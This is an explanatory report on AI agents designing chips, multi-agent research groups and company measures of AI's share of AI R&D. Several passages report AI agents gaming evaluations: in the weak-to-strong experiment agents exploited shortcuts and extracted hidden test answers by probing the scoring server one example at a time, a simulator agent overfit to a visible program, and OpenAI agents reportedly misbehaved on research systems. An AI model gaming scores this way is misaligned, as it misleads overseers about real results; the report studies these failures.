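An agent that succeeded half the time at both would score 25. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 25.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 24.5, with GPT-6 Astra at 16.8 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 16.5. Opus 5.5 came last here but first on TasteVal, so skill at choosing machine-learning experiments doesn't seem to carry over directly to hardware. The ranking also varies within the benchmark, as Fable 5.1 was the best at improving designs but had the lowest acceptance rate for building them.

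### Designing above the level of RTL

All the agents in AIChipBench wrote RTL, as many chip designers do. In high-level synthesis (HLS), the designer instead describes the calculation in a language such as C++, and a compiler writes the RTL. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps agents too.

The team, from the University of California, Los Angeles, assembled 11 tasks from areas such as language models and robotics. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol had five rounds of up to an hour each to produce a design that ran as fast as possible. A hidden test checked each design for correctness, and the design had to fit within 60% of an FPGA's resources after placement and routing.

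Designs made with HLS ran 2.3 times as fast on average as those written directly in RTL. When the agents then edited the RTL that the compiler had produced, the advantage rose to 2.6 times. That figure comes from 13 pairs of designs on eight of the tasks, because some tasks were set up for other comparisons and Gemini failed to produce a working RTL design for three. Each experiment ran only once, so the exact numbers could easily change if the experiments were repeated.

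One task was to remove overlapping boxes from an object detector's output. In HLS, Gemini specified 256 parallel units with two one-line instructions, and the compiler turned the design into almost 44,000 lines of RTL. When Gemini wrote the RTL itself, it produced 378 lines that handled 32 boxes at a time in one stage and eight in another. The HLS version was 12 times as fast.

But it also used about 118,000 lookup tables, compared with about 5,500. The agents were asked for speed within a generous limit, so this was allowed, but it would have failed AIChipBench's 2% rule by a wide margin. The 2.6-fold result therefore shows that HLS helps agents use the space available to them, not that they get 2.6 times the performance from the same chip area.

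On two small tasks, the stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better without HLS, and the RTL it wrote directly was almost twice as fast as its HLS design. HLS helped the weaker model, Gemini, more. On the six tasks where both models succeeded with both methods, Gemini achieved 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's speed-up in RTL and 95% in HLS. Ding and colleagues conclude that the compiler contains design knowledge that the agents can use. People put that knowledge there, but agents working alone could still use it, as human designers do.

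The agents often made clever edits to the compiler's output. One circuit multiplied a number q by both a minimum and a maximum and kept the larger product. The sign of q determines which product is larger, so Gemini changed the circuit to choose the minimum or maximum first and multiply only once. This cut the number of multiplier blocks from 64 to 32 without slowing the circuit.

### Designing hardware and software together

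In both tests, people had decided what the circuit should compute. An architect also has to decide which parts of a program to build special hardware for. By Amdahl's law, even a very fast accelerator does little to speed up a program if the calculation it handles takes up only a small part of the running time.

*HSCO-Bench* (Tsai, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this decision part of the task. The agent receives an ordinary program, such as a small image classifier. It has to find the slow part, design an accelerator for it in HLS, rewrite the program to use the accelerator, and connect everything to a simple processor on an FPGA. The researchers then run the whole system, compare its output with the original program's, and count the processor cycles it saves.

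Only two of the five models tested produced valid systems. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 70% of the time across ten programs, with an average speed-up of 2.3 times, and the best single result was 16 times. The designs were conservative. No design used more than about an additional 24% of the FPGA's capacity, although the researchers had told the agents to make the programs as fast as possible within that capacity. In one case GPT-5.4 added no hardware, and the program ran no faster.

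These models date from early 2026, and current ones would probably do better. Their failures are still informative, because Tsai and colleagues found that the models had the most trouble designing the accelerator and connecting it to the rest of the system. The agents also had a template for the accelerator and detailed instructions for connecting it, which a team starting a new chip would have to work out for itself.

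*CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the University of California, Berkeley, for building automatic design loops out of agents, simulators and commercial chip tools. Its five case studies have no common score, so they are closer to demonstrations than to a benchmark, but the checks were unusually extensive.

In one case study, an agent added three sets of new instructions to BOOM, an open-source processor. The agent wrote the register-transfer-level (RTL) code, and a test loop checked each version with a few simple programs, then with existing tests of the old instructions, and then with long random mixtures of old and new instructions. The loop returned any failure to the agent with a record of what had happened. With two of the three sets, the finished processor correctly ran a standard set of test programs totalling 25.5 trillion instructions, 5%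 faster with one set and 3.5% faster with the other. Synthesis for 130- and 16-nanometre manufacturing processes showed no loss of clock speed and a modest increase in area.

The agent could not see or change the checking tools, which it might otherwise have weakened. As in AIChipBench, people defined correct behaviour, here with a trusted simulator and the list of instructions.

In another CHIA loop, Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a simulator of the kind architects use to try out ideas before anybody writes RTL. Over 10 days and 202 rounds, at a cost of about $2,400, it adjusted the simulator until its timing was within 3% of BOOM's on the programs the agent could see. On hidden programs, the best version was off by just under 7%. In one of the later changes, the agent tuned a parameter to a single visible program, which made the simulator much less accurate on one of the hidden programs. Progress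 stalled about halfway through, until the researchers gave the agent a tool for testing its changes. They wrote the tool in an hour, but first they had to notice the problem and try several other remedies.

A simulator tuned to a few familiar programs could mislead every design decision that depends on it.

### From a programmable chip to a manufactured one

An FPGA is a convenient test bed because researchers can load a new design onto it within hours. But its logic blocks and wires are already in place, while designers of a custom chip also have to lay these out, distribute the clock signal and follow the foundry's rules on spacing and shape.

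Agents do worse when a test includes this work. In October 2026, Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents released Build-A-Chip-Bench, in which an agent starts with a description of a workload, chooses an architecture and produces a finished layout for a custom chip. A design's power, performance and area count only if it passes hidden tests of its function and its layout meets timing and follows the design rules. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. The same model had about half of its designs accepted in AIChipBench. The two scores measure different things, but one would expect a lower score on Build-A-Chip-Bench because an agent can fail at many more stages.

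*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents, and only 25% of their final digital designs met all the requirements after layout. The successful runs made substantial gains, but other agents lost good designs while trying to improve them or failed to repair faults they had already diagnosed. Many of the speed-up attempts in AIChipBench failed in the same ways.

Jalapeño also serves large models at high speed, whereas the AIChipBench accelerator for the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B produces about four tokens per second. Wang and colleagues struggled to build a reference design for a larger model, with 27 billion parameters. Every layer passed its tests, but the complete circuit failed 18 cases. After two revisions it still failed one or two, so the team left that model out of the benchmark.

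These tests also provide little evidence about whether agents can design novel architectures. AIChipBench fixes the arrangement of modules and uses well-known models, so an agent would get no credit for proposing a better kind of accelerator for a type of model that doesn't exist yet. Build-A-Chip-Bench leaves more of the architecture to the agent but still specifies the workload.

A test that ends with a finished layout also doesn't cover manufacturing. Wang's team measured the power that eight of the agents' designs used on the FPGA and found it close to the software's estimates. A custom chip can't be measured this way until the foundry has made it, and measuring it can reveal problems that no layout check models well, such as chips from the same wafer running at different speeds.

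## Experiments with groups of agents

Each agent in AIChipBench had to build a whole accelerator by itself. Companies rarely give that job to one engineer, and they could likewise divide it among many agents, as Verkor did when it designed VerTQ. Several research teams have tested whether a group of agents does better than a single agent.

A group of agents can beat a single agent simply by using more computing power, so a fair comparison gives both the same amount. The group then starts at a disadvantage, because its agents use some of that power to read each other's messages. To overcome this, the group needs a sensible way to divide the work, a memory that every agent can read, a rule for combining results and a way for agents to catch each other's errors.

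### How errors add up

Suppose ten agents each write one module of a chip. Each has a 5% chance of leaving a mistake in its module, and one mistake is enough to ruin the chip. If p is the chance of a mistake and n is the number of modules, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If a coordinating agent reads every module and catches three-quarters of the mistakes, p falls to 1.25% and the chance of failure to about 12%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses a model of this kind. It also quotes measurements in which independent agents multiplied the error rate by 17.2 and centrally coordinated agents multiplied it by 4.4.

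A single agent that wrote all ten modules would also have ten chances to make a mistake, so this calculation supports checking the work more than it supports avoiding groups. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and forms of organisation and found that one measure of error amplification did not significantly predict performance, so the measured factors also need careful interpretation.

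In the same study, coordination left agents with fewer tokens for each turn. Every system had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent took about seven turns, with nearly 700 tokens for each, while a group with both a coordinator and direct messages between agents took 44 turns, with about 110 tokens for each.

### Discussion compared with voting

Most comparisons that give each method the same amount of computation use exam-style questions. In a debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The usual alternative is to have one model answer the question several times and take the most common answer.

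*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) collected the results of nine such studies. In 123 comparisons, a group beat a single answer from one model, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the model could answer several times. Groups scored about 4 percentage points lower on average than baselines that used repeated answers or a matched budget. They scored lower on average in eight studies and higher in one, which used a different kind of baseline.

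One of the nine studies shows how comparing debate only with a single answer can make discussion look more useful than it is. Across 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote on the agents' first answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time.

The debate also cost more. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of separate answers that would use as many tokens as one debate:

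KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds and r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If the question and the answer are equally long, r is 0.5, and a debate among five agents over two rounds uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers, compared with five for the vote.

These debates probably add little if every agent reads the same question and can't look anything up, because their messages then contain no information about the answer that wasn't already in the question. Discussion can still help, because a model doesn't work out everything its input implies, but letting a single agent think longer can help in the same way.

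Agents can also talk each other out of correct answers. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. Accuracy then moves towards a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 that is 75%, so discussion would help a group that starts at 60% and harm one that starts at 85%. The probabilities actually depend on how many of the other agents agree, but the pattern fits a result that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites from tasks with tools, where the benefit of a group levelled off once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks.

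Some evidence favors groups. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate beat voting by 1.3 points with comparable compute on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Mixture-of-agents, in which models read and combine the answers of other models, beat voting by 2.7 points. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment on the same exam, debate scored 1.5 points lower than voting. Differences this small probably depend on the model and the settings.

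*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that single agents matched or beat groups when both had the same number of thinking tokens. Its analysis predicts that groups become competitive when a single agent can no longer make good use of everything in its context. This matters here because an agent that has spent days on a chip or a training run has a very long history to keep track of.

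### Groups that improve training code

A research agent can run an experiment and learn something the other agents don't know. Its messages can then contain new information, so the argument against debates no longer applies. But the other agents still have to use that information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a debate in which each agent held only part of the evidence, and the group did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

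Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, tried two kinds of agent group on a version of Karpathy's autoresearch. In the first, three agents worked separately on copies of the training code, and a coordinator tried to merge their changes if more than one helped. In the second, three specialists (in architecture, optimisation and efficiency) took turns editing a single copy, and the system trained the model only after six turns.

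Over 50 rounds of five-minute training runs, the separate agents found seven improvements and the specialists found three. The specialists' mistakes built up as they edited each other's code, such as when one agent left out an import or changed the size of a matrix that another agent's code depended on. But the separate agents could train at least three candidates per round, while the specialists usually trained one. Seven improvements from roughly 150 runs is a slightly lower rate than three from 50, so the specialists may have used the GPU more efficiently.

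The two groups also searched differently. The separate agents concentrated on shrinking one part of the network, reducing it in repeated steps from four times the model's width to three-quarters of it. The specialists changed several things together, such as the attention pattern and the learning-rate schedule. All the agents used GLM models that are now well behind the best, and specialists using a stronger model would probably make fewer coding mistakes.

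Shared memory can prevent some of this waste. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Bruss and Goldblum, 2026) found that research agents working on tables of data repeatedly fixed the same bugs in different branches of their search. A debugging assistant that shared what it learned with every branch recovered some of the lost compute.

#### AutoScientists

The best evidence that a group can help with training research comes from Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*. Their system has nine agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no agent in charge. It works like this:

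1. The agents read the task, the best version so far and a shared forum. They propose directions, criticise each other's proposals and divide themselves into teams.
2. In each team, analysts study the log of past experiments and propose new ones. They favour directions that few agents have tried and those that have produced large effects.
3. Other agents carry out the experiments and record every result, including failures, where all teams can read it. If an improvement is small enough to be luck, they repeat the run with a different random seed before accepting it.
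4. When a team stops making progress, for example after ten experiments without an improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and may form new teams.

The researchers compared this group with a single autoresearch agent on the same small language model. Both started with an error of 0.998 bits per byte of text. The group reached about 0.978 in 34 experiments and the single agent in 65. In a second comparison, both started from a version that the group had improved to 0.9777, with the same list of failed ideas. The group accepted seven more improvements in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, while the single agent found none in 100.

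One of the seven improvements appears to be a corrected measurement of the starting version, not a change to it, and the total gain was only about half a percent. But the first improvement swapped the order of two steps in the attention calculation, which the single agent never proposed in its 100 attempts. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values.

Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered, keeping the total compute the same.

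| Version of the group | Lowest error |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.9777 |
| Teams formed by the agents, then fixed | 0.9806 |
| No comments on each other's work | 0.9814 |
| No analysts | 0.9817 |
| Teams fixed in advance | 0.9833 |
| No shared results or comments | 0.9833 |

The smallest differences in this table are probably noise. The complete system also did best on three biomedical tasks, although the most important component varied from task to task. The last row is the most useful for judging groups in general, because its agents couldn't see each other's results. They reached only 0.9833, so having nine agents didn't help much without a way to share what they found.

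These comparisons gave both sides the same number of experiments, but the group used more tokens to discuss and analyse them. Whether that is fair depends on whether experiments or tokens are scarcer. In a five-minute test, the extra tokens could be a large part of the cost. When each experiment occupies thousands of accelerators, a company would pay for more discussion to avoid a bad experiment. Such groups should therefore be more worthwhile as experiments become more expensive.

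More hardware also gave diminishing returns. With four GPUs instead of one, the average time per experiment fell by a factor of only 2.2, because the agents took just as long to think as before.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in AI safety research. In this problem, a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model's answers are often wrong, so the strong model has to learn from them without copying the mistakes. Researchers study this as a smaller version of the problem people may face if they one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

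Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The score is called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong student's accuracy after training with the agents' method, and C is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct answers, a method that got the student to 75% would score 0.75.

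The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own isolated workspace. They posted findings to a forum and uploaded their code to shared storage. They did not have the correct answers for the training or test data, so they sent their predictions to a separate server for scoring, with no limit on the number of submissions.

Within five days, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The work took 800 hours of agent time in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23.

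This is a remarkable difference, but two features of the experiment favoured the agents. The people were tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also received unlimited feedback from the test set, which the researchers acknowledge made it effectively a validation set. No single agent had the same 800 hours, so the result can't show how much of the success came from working as a group.

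#### Different starting directions

The experiment compared groups of nine agents in two settings. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague research direction in one setting and with no direction in the other. The agents with different directions improved faster and finished with a higher score.

The researchers sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families and measured their variety with entropy:

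H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents all work on different families, H is about 3.2 bits, and if they all work on the same one, it is zero. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Groups of identical models are prone to this because they tend to propose the same idea first.

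The agents did worse with more detailed instructions. When the team had Claude write a large set of specific ideas in advance, many sounded good but failed, and the ideas were again concentrated in a few families. Giving the agents a fixed sequence of research steps also worked less well than letting them decide for themselves. When they could decide, they often ran a quick test that used little compute before starting a full training run. These observations come from development runs and are more tentative than the main result.

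How agents shared findings also mattered. They did best when every finding was copied into their own workspace, where they could browse. When they had to search a remote database by keyword, they missed results they hadn't known to look for. But good access to findings is probably only part of what a group needs, since notes from earlier tasks did little to improve the final results of the agents that Qin and colleagues tested.

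#### Cheating and transfer

The agents found several ways to cheat, none of which the researchers had predicted. On a set of mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. On a coding task, they ran the programs to see which worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. Some agents trained models using the same method with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to do best, and used it to train the next model.

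The cleverest trick extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent changed its prediction for only one test example and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the right answer for that example. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours, which would have made research very difficult. Agents could also share a trick like this on a forum as easily as a real discovery, so a group needs someone or something to check how agents obtained their results.

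The researchers tested two of the discovered methods on new datasets, changing only the methods' settings. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding, which is good evidence that it was not specific to one test set. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, combines this with the student's own prediction, and trains the student on the corrected answers. The production model improved by half a point, which could easily have been noise. The student's predictions were too weak to correct the teacher's answers. The researchers suspect that their way of getting predictions from the model was too simple, so the method might still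 work. But they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

According to Anthropic, people's only meaningful contribution was setting the direction. That included choosing a problem that could be scored, writing the scoring method and noticing the cheating. Agents working without people would have to do all of this themselves.

### Beacon: different roles in accelerator design

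The agents in these two experiments mostly did the same kind of work on different ideas, whereas the three agents in *Beacon* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) have different jobs. They search for good designs for an accelerator made of several smaller pieces of silicon, called chiplets, in one package. The first agent studies a simulator's report to find which parts of a language model run slowly or use too much energy. The second works out why, and the third changes the hardware design. A shared memory of earlier attempts helps the third agent avoid repeating mistakes.

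The agents choose the number of chiplets, the computing power and memory of each, the speed of the connections, and how the software divides the work. They try to minimise

latency × energy × cost × penalty

where the penalty grows as the design moves away from a target amount of computing power. One evaluation takes about 20 minutes, so each search is limited to 100 rounds.

For a medium-sized accelerator, the agents first made all eight chiplets a type that keeps a model's weights in place while data moves past them. This type suited the largest calculations but not one part of attention. The agents then tried adding several chiplets of another type, but found that too many left some chiplets idle, and eventually kept only one of the second type.

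Beacon's final score (lower is better) was 79% lower than that of the best of three conventional search methods on a small accelerator, 77% lower on the medium one and 25% lower on the largest. But most of this advantage came from using a language model rather than from using several agents. On the medium accelerator, a version with one agent scored 1.5 times as high as the three-agent version, and the best conventional method scored 4.35 times as high as the three-agent version. Conventional methods receive only a final number, whereas a language model can use details in the report, such as a chiplet running out of memory.

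A factor of 1.5 is still a useful gain from dividing the work, but it comes from a single task. Replacing the model with Claude Opus 4.8 made the three-agent system's score 1.28 times as high, so part of the difference could be variation between runs. The comparison also fixed the number of rounds but not the number of tokens. This matters little in practice because the simulator took about three-quarters of the running time and the model calls for the whole search cost about $5.

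Beacon's output is far from a finished chip. Its agents choose from a list of allowed values and do not write RTL, and no one has built the designs.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

Groups of agents appear to be easier to scale up when their work can be checked exactly. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, dividing each proof into smaller goals. With GPT-5, giving one group more model calls worked better than starting a second group, up to about 1,200 calls. For agents that worked one step after another, the limit was about 22 calls.

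OpenAI used a far larger group on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents found a proof that the equations can break down. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of roughly 13 million each. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars".

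OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other. Some groups tried to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always behave well, and others tried to prove the opposite. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later, staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* accurately describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

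The agents did the mathematics, but people decided when to concentrate on one problem and when to share ideas between groups. OpenAI also replaced the model with a better-trained version during the run and did not report a comparison with a smaller group, so it is hard to know whether the proof needed 10,000 agents. The Euler result suggests far fewer can sometimes be enough.

Once the agents had a proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This check makes such a large group practical, because Lean can confirm one agent's success even if the other 9,999 fail.

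Chip design has no comparable check. An evaluator that wrongly accepts one faulty design in a thousand would let through about ten of 10,000, and somebody would have to find those ten before tape-out. The problem was much worse in AIChipBench, where most of the accepted designs that Wang's team retested failed at least once. Scores in training research are noisy, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, as Anthropic's production test showed.

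The agents would also have to wait for hardware. Mathematical agents mostly need computing power for their own reasoning, but these agents would also need it to run experiments. If 10,000 agents each ran one five-minute training experiment per hour on a single GPU, the experiments alone would keep more than 800 GPUs busy. Experiments large enough to settle a question about a leading model can need thousands of accelerators each, so a company could run only a few at a time. Adding agents would then improve the choice of experiments without increasing their number much.

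### Improving chips and training software together

None of these experiments had a group improve both a chip and training software and then use the results for another round. Beacon changed hardware and some software settings together, but its software ran finished models and did not train new ones. On its largest accelerator, most of the improvement came from processing more requests at once, which is a software setting. HSCO-Bench also combined hardware and software design, but only for ordinary programs and a single round.

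AutoScientists started a second round from the training code it had improved in the first. But as in autoresearch, that code trained a separate small model, so the agents themselves were no more capable in the second round.

Researchers could try a small version of the full loop with an FPGA. Agents would design an accelerator, load it onto the FPGA within hours, and improve the software that trains a model on it. But any model small enough to train that way would be far too weak to do the next round of research. A group of agents that trained its own successor on its own chip would need thousands of manufactured accelerators, and would have to wait for a foundry to make new ones each time it changed the hardware.

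## Company records of AI's share of research

The companies that train the leading models have the thousands of accelerators that these experiments lacked, and their employees already use each model to help build the next. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures on how much of this work AI does. Some figures count the code AI wrote, some the work it led, and some the tasks it finished without help. These measures can differ widely, because an agent may write every line of a program while a person decides what the program should do, rejects drafts and points out bugs.

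### Code written by AI

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged, or added to the shared collection of programs that the company runs. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more, but that figure also covers scripts and experimental code.

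Anthropic also counts the code each engineer merges. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer.

Combining the two figures shows how rough they are. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If Claude writes 80% of them, the other 160 lines still exceed the engineer's entire 2024 output. People are probably not typing more code than before, and one employee had not written any for about five months. Much of the remainder must be Claude's work that the company failed to attribute or code that ordinary programs generated, both of which Anthropic mentions.

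The company says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had made a similar point in October 2025. It guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But the company is unlikely to have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so Claude didn't save it four years of work.

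Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and is now about as good. The company also has Claude review every proposed code change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past the company's engineers and caused incidents on the claude.ai website.

### Work led by AI

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses Epoch AI's automation scale, on which AI "leads" a piece of work if it does most of it from high-level instructions while people supervise. "Collaborates" is a lower level.

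Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to 杨's Chinese news report *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*. More than 90% of the work had reached the level of collaboration or higher, but none of the work Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a new model does badly on a benchmark. If the researcher proposes each test and Claude writes the code for it, the two are collaborating. Claude would probably count as leading if it chose the tests, ran them and explained the result, even though the researcher chose the question and could reject the answer.

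An increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but part of it may come from where the line between "collaborates" and "leads" falls on the scale. If models improve steadily at many similar tasks, many of them can cross that line at about the same time.

The 26% also isn't a measure of speed. If the work that Claude led took no human time at all, and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only

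1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

### OpenAI's research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI instead set itself a target of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) says the goal was met. The company defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the automated AI researcher that OpenAI plans for March 2028 would also set its own research questions and need less supervision.

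OpenAI wrote this definition and judged the result itself, and the announcement doesn't name a test for the intern to pass. The usage figures are more informative. In mid-August, agents in the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model time a day at customer prices, which would come to more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day.

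The 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. A better model could also lower the figure, because a job that takes an agent one hour adds a quarter as much to the total as one that takes four. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour in August. The two companies' ratios aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's covers the whole company and counts only agents that people use interactively.

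OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents probably caused some of the increase, but OpenAI's compute also grew a great deal over the same period.

Changes in how researchers get help are perhaps better evidence, though OpenAI describes them partly from anecdotes. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers probably wouldn't have stopped asking their colleagues unless the agents' answers were usually good enough.

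In the summer of 2026, agents misbehaved on OpenAI's research systems, so the company paused some of its training while it tightened security.

### How often people step in

Anthropic measures how often Claude Code succeeds unaided in a session, which is one stretch of work with a user. Another copy of Claude reads the record and counts the session as a success if Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

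In one session of this difficulty, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the incident. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that was causing the crashes, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two or three days.

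The rise is large enough that some of it is surely real. But Anthropic warns that the rate also changes when people bring different work to Claude, and users may have learned which problems it can handle. A judge from the same family of models may also miss the mistakes the agent missed. A session is also short compared with a research project. If a project needed five sessions in a row, each with an independent 76% chance of going well, all five would go well about 25% of the time.

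OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would need to do them. In the six months before September, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. This figure excludes failed tasks. If agents succeeded at 70% of all tasks of this length, for example, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help. The figure also doesn't distinguish between a one-line clarification and a rescue from a hopeless approach.

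This intervention rate is compatible with OpenAI's claim about the intern, because the definition allows for human direction, but it suggests that the intern needs a lot of direction. OpenAI also found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so they presumably need help more often on tasks that would take a person several days.

AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google's own safety assessment in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concluded that some parts of AI R&D are becoming automated while people remain involved, but found no significant acceleration of AI R&D overall.

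### The three companies compared

The closest these records come to a common scale is the share of work that AI did with little or no human help.

| Company | What counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No person steered or contributed | Code changes | About 12% |
| Anthropic | AI did most of the work from high-level instructions | AI R&D | About 26% |
| OpenAI | Nobody intervened | Successful tasks of four to eight hours | Under 50% |
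| Anthropic | The agent succeeded without correction | Most open-ended coding sessions | 76% |

The order of the rows doesn't rank the companies. Anthropic's 26% is closer to Google's 12% than to Anthropic's other figure, so the definition matters at least as much as the company. Google's measure is the strictest, since a single helpful remark from a researcher could count as steering. Anthropic might still count work that included the same remark as led by AI.

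The data also come from different months, in a year when the share of Anthropic's work led by AI rose from almost nothing to a quarter. The 76% figure is from May, the 26% figure is from August, and Google published its figure in October.

Broadly, AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google and does a substantial minority of the work with only light supervision. People still direct the research at all three companies, and none of the records shows AI taking a new model from first idea to release without them.

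The records also contain little information about chips. OpenAI's classification of its agents' work lists hardware only under running models, alongside training runs and serving.

### How much faster employees think they work

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and conducted 53 longer interviews. On average, the employees thought Claude made them about 50% more productive. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway.

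The question's wording sensibly excluded the extra tools and clean-up jobs that people take on only because AI makes them easy. But respondents had to imagine doing their current work without AI, and many had not worked without it for a year or more. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower than reported, partly because people may not have thought carefully about the question.

People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. The tools were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still overestimate how much AI helps them. If Anthropic's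 employees overestimated by the same ratio, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold, though there is no reason to expect the same ratio. METR has since found the trial hard to repeat, because many programmers no longer want to do their tasks without AI.

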